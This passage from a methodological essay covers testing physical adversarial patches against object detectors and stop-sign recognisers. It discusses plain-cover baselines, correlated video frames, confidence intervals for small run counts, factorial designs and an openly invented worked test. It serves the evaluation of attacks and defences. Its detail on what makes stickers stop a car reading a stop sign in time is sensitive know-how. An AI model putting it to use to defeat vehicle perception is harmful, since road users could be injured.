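| 0.38 m | 0.711 | −0.243 | −0.264 | −0.293 | −0.307 | −0.301 |
| 0.45 m | 0.851 | −0.132 | −0.079 | −0.035 | −0.147 | −0.142 |
| 0.60 m | 0.786 | −0.060 | −0.146 | −0.092 | −0.041 | −0.106 |
| 0.90 m | 0.899 | −0.088 | −0.019 | −0.013 | −0.010 | −0.004 |

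At 0.30 metres, the optimised patches cut confidence by 0.32 to 0.36, while the plain squares cut it by 0.23 to 0.27. On average, a plain square had about 70% of the effect of an optimised patch. At 0.60 metres, the black square cut confidence by 0.146, more than any of the three optimised patches. At 0.90 metres, the white square had a larger effect than all three.

The smaller patches give a different picture. These are the average changes at 0.30 metres:

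| Patch size | Share of the picture | Plain squares | Optimised patches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6.3% | +0.012 | −0.176 | 0.188 |
| Medium | 10.7% | −0.198 | −0.303 | 0.105 |
| Large | 14.2% | −0.251 | −0.347 | 0.096 |

The large patches had the strongest effect, but the small ones are the best evidence that the pattern itself matters, because a plain square of the same size had no effect. However, the small patches worked only at close range, and none lowered confidence by more than 0.04 at distances of 0.38 metres or more.

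D'Urso and colleagues measured confidence instead of missed detections. With the strongest patch, the average confidence was 0.42, which is above a detection threshold of 0.25 but below one of 0.50, so we can't tell how often the car would have missed the sign. Differences of a few hundredths may also mean little, because moving the clean sign from 0.38 to 0.45 metres changed its confidence by 0.14, about as much as the strongest patch did at any distance of 0.45 metres or more.

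The car never moved, and all the pictures were taken from very close. If the large patch's area in the picture shrank with the square of the distance, the patch still covered about 1.6% of the picture at 0.90 metres. In a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, that is the area of a square 121 pixels wide. With a camera focal length of 1,000 pixels, a whole stop sign appears that wide at 6.3 metres, which is far too close for a car at 25 mph to stop in time.

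### Removing the effect of covering

How much of a patch's effect comes from covering the object depends on what the tester measures. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, pasted patches onto the roofs of cars in aerial pictures. A random patch lowered the detector's mean average precision from 56% to 20%, and an optimised patch lowered it to 6%. The random patch produced 72% of the optimised patch's effect on precision, but only 40% of its effect on the detector's confidence. A plain square on a stop sign might likewise account for a larger share of the missed detections than of the drop in the QCar's confidence.

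Covering part of an object sometimes has almost no effect on detection. In a road test from *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), the detector found a pedestrian with a blank sheet of A4 paper at more than 90% confidence, but missed the same person when the sheet carried an adversarial patch.

A tester can subtract the failures caused by covering the sign alone. *AdvScene* subtracts the failure rate of the clean object from that of the altered one, and the same calculation works with a covered sign in place of the clean object. Liang and colleagues instead count only pictures in which the model still finds the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size as the pattern. This conditional rate is the 2017 formula from Eykholt and colleagues, with a covered object in place of the clean one. Liang and colleagues argue that subtraction can understate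 a pattern's effect when the grey patch alone causes many failures.

Suppose a plain cover hides a sign from a detector in 60 of 100 positions, and the adversarial pattern hides it in those 60 and 30 more. Subtraction gives the pattern's extra failures over all positions, which is 30 percentage points. The conditional rate counts only the 40 positions where the detector still finds the sign under the plain cover. The pattern hides it in 30 of those, or 75%. This rate may rest on few pictures. In one set of street scenes, a model detected the person behind the grey patch in only 305 of 999. Testers should publish the counts for each combination of results so that readers can calculate both figures.

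### Many frames, few independent results

Neighbouring video frames show almost the same picture, so a thousand frames contain far less information than a thousand separate tests. Statisticians estimate how much less with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

Here *n* is the total number of frames and *m* is the number in each recording. The correlation *r* is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between recordings. It is 0 if the frames are independent and 1 if all the frames in a recording give the same result.

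*Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions* applies the formula to heart cells. With 20 cells from each of 10 rats and a correlation of 0.5 between cells from the same rat, the 200 cells provide as much information as about 19 independent cells. Frames from the same video are also correlated, like cells from the same rat.

The 2018 indoor poster video by Eykholt and colleagues had 236 frames. With a correlation of 0.3, its effective size would be 236/(1 + 235 × 0.3), or about 3. Filming twice as many frames per second would hardly help, because the effective size of one recording can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 3.3 here. Ten recordings of 24 frames each, 240 frames in total, would have an effective size of about 30.

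Even a weak correlation matters in long recordings. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that with 1,000 observations per group and a correlation of only 0.01, the true standard error is 3.3 times the naive one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that in tests of language models, related questions can make the standard error more than three times the naive one. It recommends reporting the number of groups as well as the number of questions, which for a drive-by test means the number of runs as well as the number of frames.

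A tester with only one recording can't estimate *r*, because that requires comparing recordings. The formula also treats the frames within a recording as interchangeable, so it works better within one distance band than over a whole approach to the sign.

### What ten successes in ten runs show

A result for each run avoids most of the problem with correlated frames, but leaves few results. The usual 95% interval for a success rate *p* is

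$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an attack succeeds in all ten runs, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from 100% to 100%, as if the attack could never fail. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval extends down to 69%, because an attack with a 69% success rate would still succeed in all ten runs about 2.5% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared such intervals on simulated test results with known true rates. With 100 results per test, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer results. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval over the Clopper–Pearson interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that the Wilson interval and the Bayesian Jeffreys interval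 performed best on small sets of yes-or-no results.

| Successes | Usual interval | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100–100% | 29–100% | 44–100% |
| 10 of 10 | 100–100% | 69–100% | 72–100% |
| 15 of 20 | 56–94% | 51–91% | 53–89% |
| 35 of 35 | 100–100% | 90–100% | 90–100% |

The first row applies to the hiding attacks that fooled one production car in all three runs. These attacks can work, but their true success rate could be well below half.

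Small samples also make it hard to compare two models. In the printed test by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 6 of 16 readings were correct with ordinary training and 12 of 16 with the new method. Even if the 16 cases were independent, the Wilson intervals would be 18–61% and 51–90%, which overlap.

Filming in rounds makes comparisons more precise. Bowyer and colleagues explain that when two models answer the same questions, the difficulty of each question largely cancels out. Similarly, when a tester films two signs minutes apart in the same light, the effect of the lighting largely cancels out.

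### Separating the crop, the resizing and the distance

Cropping and resizing happen in software, so a tester can apply every combination to the same frames without driving again. An experiment that tests every combination of its factors is called a factorial design. Three crops, three resizing methods and four distance bands give 36 combinations for each sign.

A smaller, invented example shows why the combinations matter. Suppose that an attack on a classifier has these success rates, with each distance band using the same frames for all four combinations and the clean sign as a control:

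| Distance | Hand crop, area resizing | Hand crop, nearest-neighbour | Detector's box, area resizing | Detector's box, nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 80% | 76% | 70% | 66% |
| 20–30 m | 70% | 50% | 40% | 20% |

On average, replacing the hand crop with the detector's box lowers the attack's success rate by 20 percentage points, nearest-neighbour resizing lowers it by 12, and the greater distance lowers it by 28. But changing the crop lowers it by only 10 points at close range and by 30 points farther away. This 20-point difference is an interaction, meaning that the crop's effect depends on the distance. It is plausible because a box error of a few pixels matters more when the sign is small.

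Suppose the tester starts from the top left cell and changes one factor at a time. The success rate falls by 10 points with the detector's box, by 4 with the other resizing method and by 10 with distance. If these losses simply added up, the rate for the hardest combination would be 56%, but it is actually 20%.

All the columns have to use only frames in which the detector found the sign, because the detector supplies no box for the other frames. The tester should report the missed frames separately. The cells are not independent, since they share frames, so a sound way to estimate the uncertainty is to calculate each difference within every run and then see how much it varies between runs.

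### An invented test from start to finish

Suppose that a tester wants to know whether two stickers can keep a two-stage recogniser from reading a stop sign in time. Before filming, the tester writes down these settings:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | The system does not read "stop" in time; missing the sign and giving it another label both count |
| One success | The system has not accepted the stop sign when the car is 29 m away |
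| Stopping distance | 29 m at 25 mph, with one second of reaction and braking at 3.5 m/s² |
| Signs | Clean; altered; plain stickers of the same size in the same places |
| Camera | The car's own camera, 1,280 by 720 pixels, 30 frames per second, focal length 1,000 pixels |
| Crop and resizing | The recogniser's own boxes; area resizing, with two other methods as a check |
| Frame rule | The system accepts the sign after three "stop" readings in a row and then keeps it |
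| Runs | 20 rounds, each with one run past each sign in random order |
| Frames counted | All frames from 49 to 9 m, including those without a box |

The 60 runs give these results:

| Measure | Clean sign | Covered sign | Altered sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames not read as "stop", 39–49 m | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Frames not read as "stop", 29–39 m | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Frames not read as "stop", 19–29 m | 5% | 15% | 45% |
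| Frames not read as "stop", 9–19 m | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| All frames | 24% | 35% | 59% |
| Runs in which the system did not accept the sign in time | 1 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Wilson interval for the runs | 1–24% | 15–52% | 53–89% |

By the definition set in advance, the attack succeeded in 75% of runs. A tester who counted only frames of the altered sign would report 59%. Subtracting the covered sign's 30% from the 75% leaves 45 percentage points that the plain stickers can't explain. Of the 30 points subtracted, 5 match the clean sign's failure rate and the other 25 are the effect of covering the sign.

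In 10 of the 20 rounds, the system failed on the altered sign but not on the covered one, and in 1 round the reverse happened. It failed on both in 5 rounds and on neither in 4. If the pattern made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1 would occur in only about 1% of such tests. In the 14 rounds where the system did not fail on the covered sign, it failed on the altered sign 10 times, a conditional rate of 71%, with an interval of 45% to 88%.

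The frame results need wider confidence intervals than the number of frames suggests, because frames from the same run are correlated. Each run has about 27 frames in a 10-metre band, so each figure is based on about 540 frames. If the correlation within runs is 0.5, the effective sample size is only 39. The Wilson interval for the 80% result at 29 to 39 metres would then be roughly 65% to 90%, compared with 76% to 83% if all 540 frames were independent.

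All 20 runs used the same copy of each sign, the same camera and the same stretch of road, so the intervals reflect only the variation between repeated drives under those conditions. A different printout or road could move the result outside the intervals.

### Published benchmarks, reporting standards and cost

Several recent studies recommend parts of this protocol. D'Urso and colleagues conclude that tests of physical patches need plain covers as baselines. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* argues that success rates based on video frames don't allow a fair comparison between patches. It proposes a laboratory test in which a screen displays the patches in front of life-size cardboard figures. The tester can swap an adversarial patch for random noise or a black screen without moving anything, and repeat the test at set distances from 2 to 9 metres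 and at set angles.

The screen gives very good control, but it leaves out printing and emits its own light, whereas a road sign reflects light. Testing signs on a screen would suit an early comparison of patterns but could not replace a test with printed signs.

Other benchmarks cover more conditions with fewer pictures of each. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) photographed 30 printed patches at three distances, five light levels and many angles, with 540 frames in total. That is 18 frames per patch, and the distances and light levels alone make 15 combinations. Such a test can show that a defence works in varied conditions, but not how often it works in any one of them.

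Each additional view takes less work to test in simulation. *AdvScene* evaluated more than 2,400 images per reconstructed scene, about eight times the number of photographs per scene in its physical check, but its simulation was unreliable beyond 3 metres. *MetAdv* (2025) links a driving simulator to tests of real hardware and complete vehicles, so a tester can move to a more realistic stage once the attack has worked in the previous one. If the tester uses early results to choose a pattern or a distance, the final rate should come from new runs (proposal), because the selection will otherwise inflate it.

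Poor documentation also limits what other teams can check. *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* describes a 2023 attempt by Hamon and Junklewitz to reproduce GRAPHITE, a published attack on sign classifiers. In digital tests using the attack's own simulated changes of view and light, their version succeeded 75% of the time, close to the original code's 78%. With a different set of changes, the rate fell to 55%. When they attached printed patches to a real stop sign in a laboratory, slightly adjusting the camera could make a successful attack fail.

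Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre point out that papers seldom document how researchers print and place their patches, and that no standard procedure existed, although ISO/IEC and ETSI were already developing standards for AI security. A useful test record would therefore include the printer, the paper type and finish, the exact position of the pattern and photographs of the completed sign.

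At the pace of the production-car tests by Wang and colleagues, the 60 runs of the invented test would take about three hours, a third of it spent on the covered sign. Testing every combination of three crops and three resizing methods on the roughly 6,400 stored frames would require classifying about 58,000 images, but no extra driving.
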